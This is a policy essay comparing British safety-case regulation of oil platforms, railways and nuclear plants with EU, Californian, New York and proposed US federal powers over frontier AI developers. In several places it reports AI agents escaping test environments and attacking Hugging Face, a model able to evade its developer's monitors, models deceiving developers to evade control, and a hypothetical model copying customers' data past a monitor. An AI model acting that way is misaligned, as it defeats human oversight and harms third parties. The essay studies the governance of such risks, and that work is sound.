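Companies can change their policies faster than Parliament can change the law, whether to add safeguards or to drop them. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and then extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while Britain's cyber bill, introduced in November 2025, was still in Parliament a year later. This difference in speed is a good reason to keep technical details out of an Act, as the industrial regimes mostly do by leaving them to the safety case.

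There is good evidence that publication invites useful scrutiny. Readers found two unclear passages in Anthropic's February policy, and the company rewrote them within six weeks, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). It had earlier admitted that some of its tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In February it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that its policy did not require one. OpenAI told the public about Astra's ability to evade its monitors, whereas the public cannot read an offshore safety case. But critics can only persuade companies, and Anthropic did not restore the promise to pause when they objected to its February rewrite.

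The evidence that commercial and reputational losses work as penalties is mixed. OpenAI accepted weeks of delay after the Hugging Face incident, and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. No regulator is known to have ordered either measure, so a company will sometimes accept delay and expense for safety when the law does not require it. It is unclear whether OpenAI feared for its reputation, expected new laws or wanted to avoid another accident.

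Anthropic's reason for giving up its promise to pause suggests that commercial pressure can also work against safety, because a developer that stops alone may lose ground to its rivals. Offshore operators in British waters risk less by stopping, because their local competitors also need an accepted safety case to operate. Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate.

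## Legal powers over frontier AI in the European Union and the United States

The European Union already gives public officials part of the role that Anthropic wants third parties to play. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand a developer's safety documents, test its models, order a dangerous model off the European market and fine it. California and New York have weaker laws, and three proposals before the US Congress would go further than either state's law. None of these laws yet gives a regulator all the powers that HSE has over an oil platform.

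### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) mostly regulates AI according to its use, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The rules bind any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

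Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Like the general duties in Britain's 1974 Act, Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets goals but gives little detail on how to meet them. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies that detail. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and others have to show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta did not, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

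That chapter requires a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The report has to deal with at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. Its contents match the four parts of a safety case closely:

| Part of a safety case | Offshore example | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
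| Objective | No fire in the processing area kills anybody in the living quarters | Each systemic risk stays within limits that the developer has set |
| Scope | This platform, at stated pressures | The model's capabilities, expected uses and versions |
| Argument | Detectors, valves and a fire wall contain the leak | Why the risks are acceptable, with what safety margin, and what would make this reasoning fail |
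| Evidence | Test records and calculations | Test results, samples of the model's outputs, safeguards and outside evaluators' reports |

The third row is the most important. A developer could produce hundreds of pages of test results without ever arguing that they demonstrate safety, a fault the Military Aviation Authority found in many of its own safety cases. The Code requires developers to make that argument and to state the conditions under which it would no longer hold. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to do both.

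But the developer chooses the limits in the first row, whereas HSE sets an upper limit on risk to offshore workers. Under the Code, developers are to define tiers of risk, measure their models against them and decide for themselves which tier is too high.

### The Commission's powers and their limits

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to assess whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through the developer's interface, or access to the source code. Unlike Britain's AISI, the Commission can fine a company that refuses these requests.

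Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make the developer's promises binding.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The breach must be intentional or negligent. Supplying misleading information is a ground for a fine, so a developer that leaves failed tests out of its answers risks being fined.

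The largest omission in the EU rules, compared with the British industrial regimes, is a requirement that the regulator accept the safety case before release. A developer that has signed the Code normally sends the AI Office its Model Report by the time it releases the model. If the report is late for good reason, the developer can send an interim version and has up to 15 working days to finish. The AI Office does not have to approve either document, so a model can go on sale before the office has read its safety argument, and the Commission has to build a case for restricting it afterwards. The Code allows the developer to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but leaves that judgement to the developer.

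The Act also creates no criminal offences for these developers or their directors, and its fines are administrative. If a manager knowingly put a false test result in a Model Report, the company could be fined hundreds of millions of euros, but the manager could be prosecuted only if a national law, such as one on fraud, applied. Under the UK's offshore safety case regime, the same lie could bring a prison sentence of up to two years.

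The Commission's power to stop a model also looks slower to use than its British equivalents. An HSE inspector can serve a prohibition notice on the spot. The Commission must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model, and it can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A delay of several weeks may matter little for a slowly developing risk, but OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model.

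### The first test of the EU powers

The Commission's first known use of these powers concerns the agents that got out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October that the Commission had sent both companies requests for information, partly to find out whether the agents had broken into any organisation based in the EU.

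On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says these could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. Nearly five months after OpenAI disclosed its breach, no formal proceedings had begun. The companies had changed their own testing in the meantime, so the case was less urgent than one in which the danger continued. The Commission's response still compares poorly with that of ORR, which stopped West Coast Railway Company's trains the day after announcing its decision.

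The Commission may have no jurisdiction. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied, because both incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market. Read on its own, this exemption seems to cover an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory test.

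The Commission has several possible answers. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would have almost no effect if everything before release were exempt. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the training threshold, which they may learn before training ends. The exemption covers only the period before release, so it would not apply if a company was testing a model that Europeans could already use. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

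A further but probably weaker argument is that the exemption does not apply because it excludes "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another company's computers has reached the real world. The Act defines this kind of testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, carried out to gather data. OpenAI had meant its agents to stay inside, so their escape was an accident.

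No court has ruled on any of this, and both readings make some of the Act's words nearly redundant. The timing may give the companies another defence, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and the Commission could not fine anybody under these rules until 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case for penalising a failure that continued after that date, or a misleading answer to its October questions.

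If the exemption does cover internal testing, a European regulator would have to wait until an AI model was on the market, whereas Britain's nuclear regime is strict from construction onwards. An AI model may be most dangerous before it reaches the market, when its developer runs it without the safeguards that customers get.

### California and New York

American state law mainly requires developers to publish what they do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus around requiring developers to publish and implement safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

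California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of the duties and all of the civil penalties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Because this last duty covers unreleased models, it gives California clearer authority over internal use than the disputed European rules provide.

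SB 53 makes it unlawful for a developer to break its own framework, much as offshore operators commit an offence if they depart from an accepted safety case. It also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. To the extent that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is part of the framework it publishes under SB 53, the state's attorney general could ask a court to decide whether the company followed it when it released Astra.

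The weakness of SB 53 is that developers write the framework and can rewrite it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. No regulator has to accept the change, whereas HSE would have to accept a material change to an offshore safety case. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The law required an explanation but did not prevent the change.

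The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state definitions generally require actual harm, with an exception for models that deceive their developers to evade control. If an agent escapes and hacks a company without injuring anybody, the developer might not have to report it, unless the agent used deception in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

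New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule close to section 3 of the 1974 Act. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

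In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. People and companies harmed by a model cannot use either law to claim compensation.

### Three per cent or a million dollars

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. To compare this with the EU's maximum, suppose a developer has annual worldwide turnover of €20 billion and a euro is worth $1.15.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53, one violation |
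|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | €600 million | About €870,000 |
| Share of annual turnover | 3 per cent | 0.004 per cent |
| Time the developer takes to earn it in sales | 11 days | 23 minutes |

California would have to prove about 690 violations, each carrying the maximum penalty, to match one maximum European fine. It could plausibly count each missing report as a separate violation, but there would hardly be hundreds of them. For a company of this size, an SB 53 penalty matters mainly because of the publicity and the facts that come out in court.

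The difference is just as large for smaller developers. One with a turnover of €400 million could still face a European fine of €15 million, or 3.75 per cent of its turnover, because the cap on fines cannot fall below that amount. Its revenue of about $460 million would be below California's threshold for a large developer, so it could not receive a penalty under SB 53.

These are maximum penalties, and nobody yet knows how close to them either authority will come. The Commission has not fined any developer under these rules.

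### Consumer protection and the price of a promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has used a much older law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

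The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It does not need a law about AI to do this, because a company that advertises a safeguard it does not use may be deceiving its customers. The FTC can also compel documents and testimony, which gives it some of the powers a British safety inspector has under section 20 of the 1974 Act. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally has to obtain an order and can then seek penalties if the company breaks that order. The FTC's role is also limited to protecting consumers, and it is not obvious that a break-in at Hugging Face has harmed ordinary chatbot customers.

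Under this kind of enforcement, the more a company promises about safety, the more it can be accused of failing to deliver. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these agree with what they tell Congress and regulators. The advice is sensible, but a cautious developer could follow it by promising less. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework, although a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one.

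### Negligence as a substitute

People harmed by an AI model may be able to sue its developer for negligence under existing law in most American states and Britain. They have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused their loss.

American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

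*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose better monitoring of test environments would cost a developer $10 million, and that without it there is a 1 per cent chance of an escape that does $5 billion of damage. The expected loss is $50 million, which is more than the monitoring would cost, so a developer that went without it would be negligent. The British test of reasonable practicability is similar but favours safety more strongly, because a developer could omit a precaution only if its cost were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

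One strength of negligence law is that damages have no fixed cap tied to turnover. Another is that American claimants can obtain a company's internal documents before trial, and a safety case would be an obvious one to request. If it showed that the developer knew of a cheap safeguard and did not use it, the claimants would have much of their case. Showing that every other developer was equally careless would not be a complete defence, because American courts have held since the 1930s that a whole industry can fall below a reasonable standard.

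Courts have begun to apply this law to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue negligence and product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's death. The companies she sued later agreed to settle, so the case produced no final ruling on what care a developer owes.

Negligence law is a limited replacement for a safety regulator, though, because it normally requires somebody to have suffered harm, whereas a British company can be convicted for exposing people to a risk. A claimant also has to prove that the company could reasonably have done more, which a prosecutor relying on section 40 of the 1974 Act does not. Proving this is difficult when the company holds the relevant knowledge, and courts may disagree about *P* for an accident that has never happened before.

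Courts also often refuse compensation for purely financial harm, which could exclude many businesses that depend on a hacked network. If a criminal misused the model, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the damage. The largest disasters would cost more than any developer could pay. A company with $100 billion in assets would lose no more from a $1 trillion accident than from a $100 billion one, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to prevent the larger accident. A regulator with the power to stop the activity can use it regardless of how much the company could pay.

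### Voluntary review in Washington

The US federal government reviews new frontier models, but no statute requires developers to take part. President Trump signed an executive order establishing voluntary reviews shortly before 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes strengthening the order, on the ground that people should not have to accept AI's outputs out of faith in institutions when they could have verifiable evidence.

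The word "voluntary" may understate the pressure on developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) presents a licensing bill as a way to formalise what the administration already does in practice. The White House's AI task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, though the consequences of missing the deadline are unclear. Such informal pressure can work quickly, but the next official can drop it just as quickly, and a company that objects has no tribunal to appeal to.

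The reviewers' independence is also in doubt. Officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, long known as CAISI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), although the centre is supposed to be separate from the White House. The White House wants American AI to stay ahead of China's, which gives it a conflict of interest much like the Department of Energy's before Piper Alpha.

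In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. The coalition also asked for mandatory independent audits and for Congress to leave stronger state laws in place. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

### The three proposals before Congress

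In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could displace three state laws on frontier developers. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would still have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support.

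The revised FRONTIER Act now competes with two others. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Sorted by the five kinds of power, they differ considerably:

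| Kind of power | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | No general licence | Approval needed before release | Models must meet federal standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Orders to stop | Government can block a dangerous model | Government can block a dangerous model | Emergency orders to halt, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Inspection | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
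| Liability of the company | No criminal liability reported | No criminal liability reported | Civil penalties, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| Liability of individuals | None reported | None reported | None reported |

MONITOR comes closest to a British permissioning regime. FRONTIER would let officials block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator might struggle to explain what a blocked developer had to fix. Britain has the same gap, as its business committee found.

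SAFE AI would regulate companies' internal work most closely. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would avoid the European argument about research. The regulator could also require "meaningful human oversight" and, in effect, forbid fully automated AI research. The industrial regimes have no exact equivalent, though a nuclear licence condition that makes each stage of construction wait for ONR's consent has a similar purpose. The draft's liability rule would also help people harmed by a model, if it spares them from proving that the developer was careless.

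Jacobs describes the draft as providing civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the proposal's biggest problem. If the president signed it in March 2027, the evaluators might not have their full powers until September 2028, two years after Astra's release.

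## Which claimed benefits depend on enforcement

Even if Congress passed one of its three proposals soon, a working regulator would be a year or two away, and British ministers have no AI bill. Until then, developers will keep writing safety cases that nobody outside the company can reject. How much that matters depends on which benefits the safety cases are meant to provide. Advocates claim at least six, and some need legal powers far more than others.

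### Finding gaps, and freedom over methods

Buhl and colleagues expect a company to learn a lot from writing down its argument, because doing so reveals unstated assumptions and steps that lack evidence. They think frontier developers have more to gain than most companies, since risk assessment in their field is new and likely to contain errors.

A company can benefit from preparing a safety case without any regulator. In *Safety Cases*, a review of British experience, the Australian safety official Wilkinson (2002) argued that this preparation is the main value of a safety case. One offshore operator found long stretches of pressure-relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million correcting this. Another decided to put its crew's living quarters on a separate structure, 70 metres from the rest of the platform.

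But the second operator made its decision when it saw that safety case regulations were coming. The Nimrod team wrote a safety case without having to convince an outside regulator, and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Writing a safety case helps people who want to find faults, and a sceptical reader who can reject it gives them a reason to look. Developers may also look because they are worried about their own models, which may be why OpenAI looked for Astra's ability to evade its monitors and published what it found.

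The second benefit is flexibility. Detailed rules for frontier AI would soon be out of date, and developers would have little incentive to do more than the rules required. With a safety case, they can choose methods that suit the system. A company that writes safety cases for its own use already has this freedom, but once the law relies on safety cases, somebody must be able to tell the company that its method is not good enough.

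In Britain, companies' liability for safety comes largely from the general duty in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 to do whatever is reasonably practicable. *Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012) shows why this matters, using a dispute that followed the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed to fine BP $87 million, partly because old relief valves fell short of an industry standard. BP's lawyers answered that the standard was only a recommended practice, and that existing valves at most American refineries did not meet it either. That answer would not have helped much under the British duty, because the court would have asked whether BP could reasonably have fitted better valves. Flexible regulation therefore depends on companies being liable for the result.

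### The burden of proof

A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a developer might have to show that the chance of its system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million a year.

No test could show this directly. If a system runs for *N* years without such an event, that record alone shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the annual risk is below about 3/*N*. Showing that the risk is below one in ten million would take 30 million years without an event. The developer must therefore argue from indirect evidence, and a critic would find it just as hard to prove that the risk is higher.

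When neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Offshore, the operator bears it, but in the EU the Commission does once a model is on sale. The benefit of putting the burden on the company therefore depends on the power to refuse permission, and it is hard to see what could replace that power. A developer can accept the burden voluntarily, but it can also drop it when competition makes it expensive, much as Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

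### Informing officials, upkeep and trust

A safety case can also teach officials how a system works and where it might fail. For this they need a right to receive it and, more importantly, some means of checking it. Wilkinson reports that inspectors quite often found differences between an installation and its safety case. Some well-run installations had submitted poor safety cases, and some poor installations had submitted flattering ones. An official who could only read the documents would have ranked the installations wrongly. The Nimrod safety case described a fire suppression system that did not exist, which would have misinformed any official who relied on it. The most important powers here are inspection and the punishment of false statements.

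Buhl and colleagues also want developers to keep a safety case up to date throughout a system's life. If the case depends on the model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should measure the actual share after release. The developer should also revise the case when someone finds a new way to trick the model. Any company can do this voluntarily, but the work comes after the model has started earning money, when staff have probably moved on to the next one. Hopkins warns that a safety case may end up "gathering dust" unless a regulator's auditors check that the listed controls function. The offshore rules back upkeep with criminal penalties, but upkeep still relies on inspections and on orders to correct what inspectors find.

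The last benefit is trust among users, governments and companies that build products on a model. Legal powers contribute less to this trust than might be expected. According to Wilkinson, the public judges a safety regulator by the number and severity of accidents and by how much enforcement it can see. Safety case regimes make little enforcement visible, because the public sees an accepted document and none of the arguments that came before it. Publishing safety cases probably matters more, but offshore safety cases are still not public, despite HSE's strong powers.

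### Submission as a first step

Buhl and colleagues discuss an interim option in which developers would submit safety cases to a regulator without enforcement powers. Legislators could add those powers if evidence of serious risk emerged. Officials would gain practice in reviewing safety cases and could use what they learned about good methods to write rules for less advanced systems.

Safety cases without enforcement would inform officials to some extent and might encourage developers to look for gaps, but they would not shift the burden of proof. Officials would also have no way to discover that a safety case was misleading, so they might learn the wrong lessons from it.

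Britain has also used safety reports to regulate chemical plants. An explosion at Flixborough in 1974 killed 28 people, and a release of toxic chemicals at Seveso in Italy two years later led to a European directive. From 1984, British regulations required the most hazardous sites to submit a safety report to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), but sites did not need HSE to accept the report before they could operate. In 1999, new regulations required the authorities to prohibit a site from operating if its precautions against major accidents were seriously deficient.

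This precedent suggests that a weak requirement can grow into a stronger one, although it took 15 years. HSE was also much better placed than the regulator in the AI proposal, because its inspectors could enter the plants and serve notices throughout that time. The law also changed largely because of accidents. The government amended the 1984 regulations after the Bhopal disaster in India and again after a warehouse fire in Switzerland.

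Waiting for evidence of serious risk also makes less sense in 2026 than it did when Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024, since OpenAI has now released a model that it rates as Critical for hacking. If legislators still want a modest first step, they could let officials demand the test records behind a safety case and make it a crime to knowingly submit a false one. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but officials could trust the safety case more.

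### A false claim, discovered six weeks later

Suppose a safety case depends on one safeguard, and six weeks after operation begins a reviewer discovers that the safeguard is far weaker than documented. On the Norfolk gas platform, the valves take ninety seconds to close, not thirty. An AI company states in its safety case that a monitoring system catches 99 per cent of a model's attempts to copy confidential data out of customers' networks. The reviewer finds that the tests left out slow copying over several days, and that the true figure is 70 per cent. If the model makes 1,000 attempts a year across all its customers, about 300 will get past the monitor, instead of the 10 expected at 99 per cent.

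| | HSE, for the platform | AISI, for the model | European Commission, for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the test records | Inspectors can require them | AISI can ask for them | The Commission can demand them and fine a refusal |
| First official response | A prohibition notice, if the valves put lives at risk | A warning to the developer, and perhaps to ministers | A request for information, then possibly an evaluation of the model |
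| Operation in the meantime | Stops | Continues unless the developer stops it | Continues unless the developer stops it |
| Deciding whether the repair is adequate | HSE | The developer | The developer at first; the Commission can later order measures |
| If the company lied | Unlimited fine, and up to two years in prison for those responsible | No specific offence | Fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

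The outcome at AISI might be good, because a developer that learns its monitor misses 30 per cent of attempts has a strong reason to repair it before customers find out. But the developer may not do so if the repair is expensive or if it thinks catching 70 per cent is good enough. AISI could then publish its findings, but it might lose some of the goodwill it needs to test the next model.

The European Commission could eventually get much the same result as HSE. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice also has to update its Model Report if something seriously undermines the justification in it. But the Commission works slowly, and if it let five months pass without opening formal proceedings, roughly as it has over OpenAI's July breach, the model in this example would get about 125 attempts past its monitor.

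The example also assumes that somebody discovers the problem. HSE sends inspectors to test safety-critical equipment, so it has a fair chance of finding slow valves. AISI would find a flawed safeguard only if it were testing that particular safeguard, with the developer's agreement. Otherwise, the developer's own staff would probably have to find it, or an outside researcher would have to come across it by chance.

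### Experiments on workplace inspections

The best evidence that enforcement reduces harm comes from ordinary workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used California's random selection of some workplaces for inspection as a natural experiment. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen.

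Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 2 to 18 per cent for injury rates and 8 to 51 per cent for costs. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment or a firm's chances of survival.

In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), the same three researchers, Johnson, Levine and Toffel, studied a federal programme that also assigned some inspections at random. They found that each inspection led on average to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better. Both studies compare workplaces under the same law, so they measure the effect of an inspection,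 not of having a law.

The benefits of inspection also seem to depend on whether inspectors can impose penalties. Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) systematically reviewed research on the effectiveness of occupational health and safety enforcement, selecting 43 studies from nearly 12,000 references. They found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and weaker evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. However, the Institute for Work & Health, where the lead researcher worked, called the evidence for both findings strong in its press release.

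That second finding raises doubts about AISI's tests, which resemble inspections without penalties, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. A factory owner usually knows that a saw needs a guard, and so learns little from an inspection without a penalty. AISI's testers can tell a developer about a weakness that nobody at the company had found, which the developer may want to fix for its own reasons.

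*Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues, 2013) is more cautious. It concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not in the short term, and that the effect of fines is uncertain. It rated the quality of the evidence as low to very low.

### Publicity as a penalty

If penalties matter, bad publicity might serve as one, and AISI could use it without any new law. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, tested the effect of publicity using a rule OSHA adopted nationally in 2009. OSHA's offices issued a press release when a fine exceeded a threshold of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Workplaces just above and below the threshold had presumably behaved about equally badly, so any later difference in what happened around them was probably due to the press release.

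After an OSHA press release, other workplaces in the same industry within about five kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, reported that Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations.

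This is encouraging for a body that can publish findings but cannot impose penalties, but OSHA was publicising fines that it had imposed after inspections, so the publicity depended on its legal powers to inspect and fine. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), employers also improved only where unions were strong, probably because workers could use the bad news to demand changes. AI developers' staff have sometimes put pressure on their employers, but few belong to unions, and the people most at risk from a frontier model do not work for its developer.

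These studies also help to answer whether an unused power still improves behaviour, a question the nuclear regime leaves open. The Institute for Work & Health's president concluded that receiving a penalty changes a company far more than the mere possibility of an inspection. Johnson's results suggest that companies also react to other companies' penalties if they hear about them. Together, the findings imply that ONR's unused power to revoke a licence has less effect than its regular and visible use of smaller powers.

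### From injuries to disasters

Major accidents are too rare for researchers to measure the effect of enforcement as they can with injuries. Piper Alpha is the only oil platform disaster of its scale in British waters. If enforcement cut the rate of major accidents by 9.4 per cent, as it did with injuries in California, researchers would need a control group large enough to suffer about 1,700 accidents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

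*The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2013) studied American oil platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, which inspectors reach by helicopter. When bad weather closes part of a district, inspectors who were due to go there join colleagues visiting platforms that are still within reach. The size of an inspection team therefore varies for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the platform is. The study found that an additional inspector led to more sanctions and more severe ones. Spills, explosions, injuries and deaths then fell by a large amount over the following six and twelve months, but the fall was not statistically significant. The researchers think this is most likely because such events are too rare.

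Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, found that releases of oil and gas from British installations declined significantly between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for the installations' age, type and location. They credit both the companies and the regulator. But safety case regulations were in force throughout those years, so the decline cannot show what would have happened without them.

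It seems reasonable to assume that the finding that companies take more precautions when inspectors visit and can impose penalties also holds for frontier AI. The estimated size of the effect does not transfer, because OSHA's inspectors mostly check compliance with specific rules, whereas the reviewer of a safety case has to judge an argument. There are also too few frontier developers to measure the effect with an experiment. An AI regulator could at least count events that happen more often than disasters, such as agents leaving their test environments, as HSE counts gas releases, though Britain would first have to make developers report them.

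### Persuasion with sanctions behind it

Inspectors rarely begin with penalties, and a well-known theory supports this practice. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should try persuasion first, because it is cheap and punishment makes cooperative companies resentful. If a company does not respond, the regulator should move to a warning, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. They drew these steps as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base because regulators use it most. The prospect of the harsher steps gives a company a reason to comply while the regulator is still using persuasion.

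Wilkinson similarly said that under a safety case regime, the regulator might use its powers infrequently, but the operator had to know that the regulator had them and would use them if necessary. Improvements would then come "by persuasion rather than by compulsion".

Moderate sanctions matter as much as severe ones. If a regulator can only give advice or close a company down, the company knows it will not be closed down over a moderate failing. ORR got results from West Coast Railway Company with a temporary ban, after hesitating twice over revocation. AISI has only advice and some publicity. If Parliament gave a regulator only the power to ban a model, developers might reasonably doubt that it would use it, since a ban would also deprive British users of the model. Duties to hand over records, orders to correct specific faults and moderate fines would be more believable threats, and they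 would be less likely to deprive Britain of new models.

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied many industrial disasters, thinks statutory powers are necessary but far from sufficient. He lists five features of a working safety case regime. Companies must have a system for managing hazards, involve their workforce, make their case to a regulator that can reject it, and be under a general duty to reduce risk. The regulator must be competent, independent and well funded. Hopkins calls it "a serious error" to suppose that passing a law is enough, and thinks a regime will almost certainly fail if no competent regulator examines the documents.

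By this standard, Britain has parts of a safety case regime for frontier AI. The large developers have systems for managing hazards, and AISI has the expertise. But developers do not have to submit a safety case to anyone who can reject it, and nobody has established that the general duty in the 1974 Act covers a model's effects on the public. Expertise is usually the hardest part to build, so Britain could probably create a regulator faster than most countries. That regulator would have to pay well because, as Hopkins points out, inspectors must be able to talk to companies' risk managers as equals.

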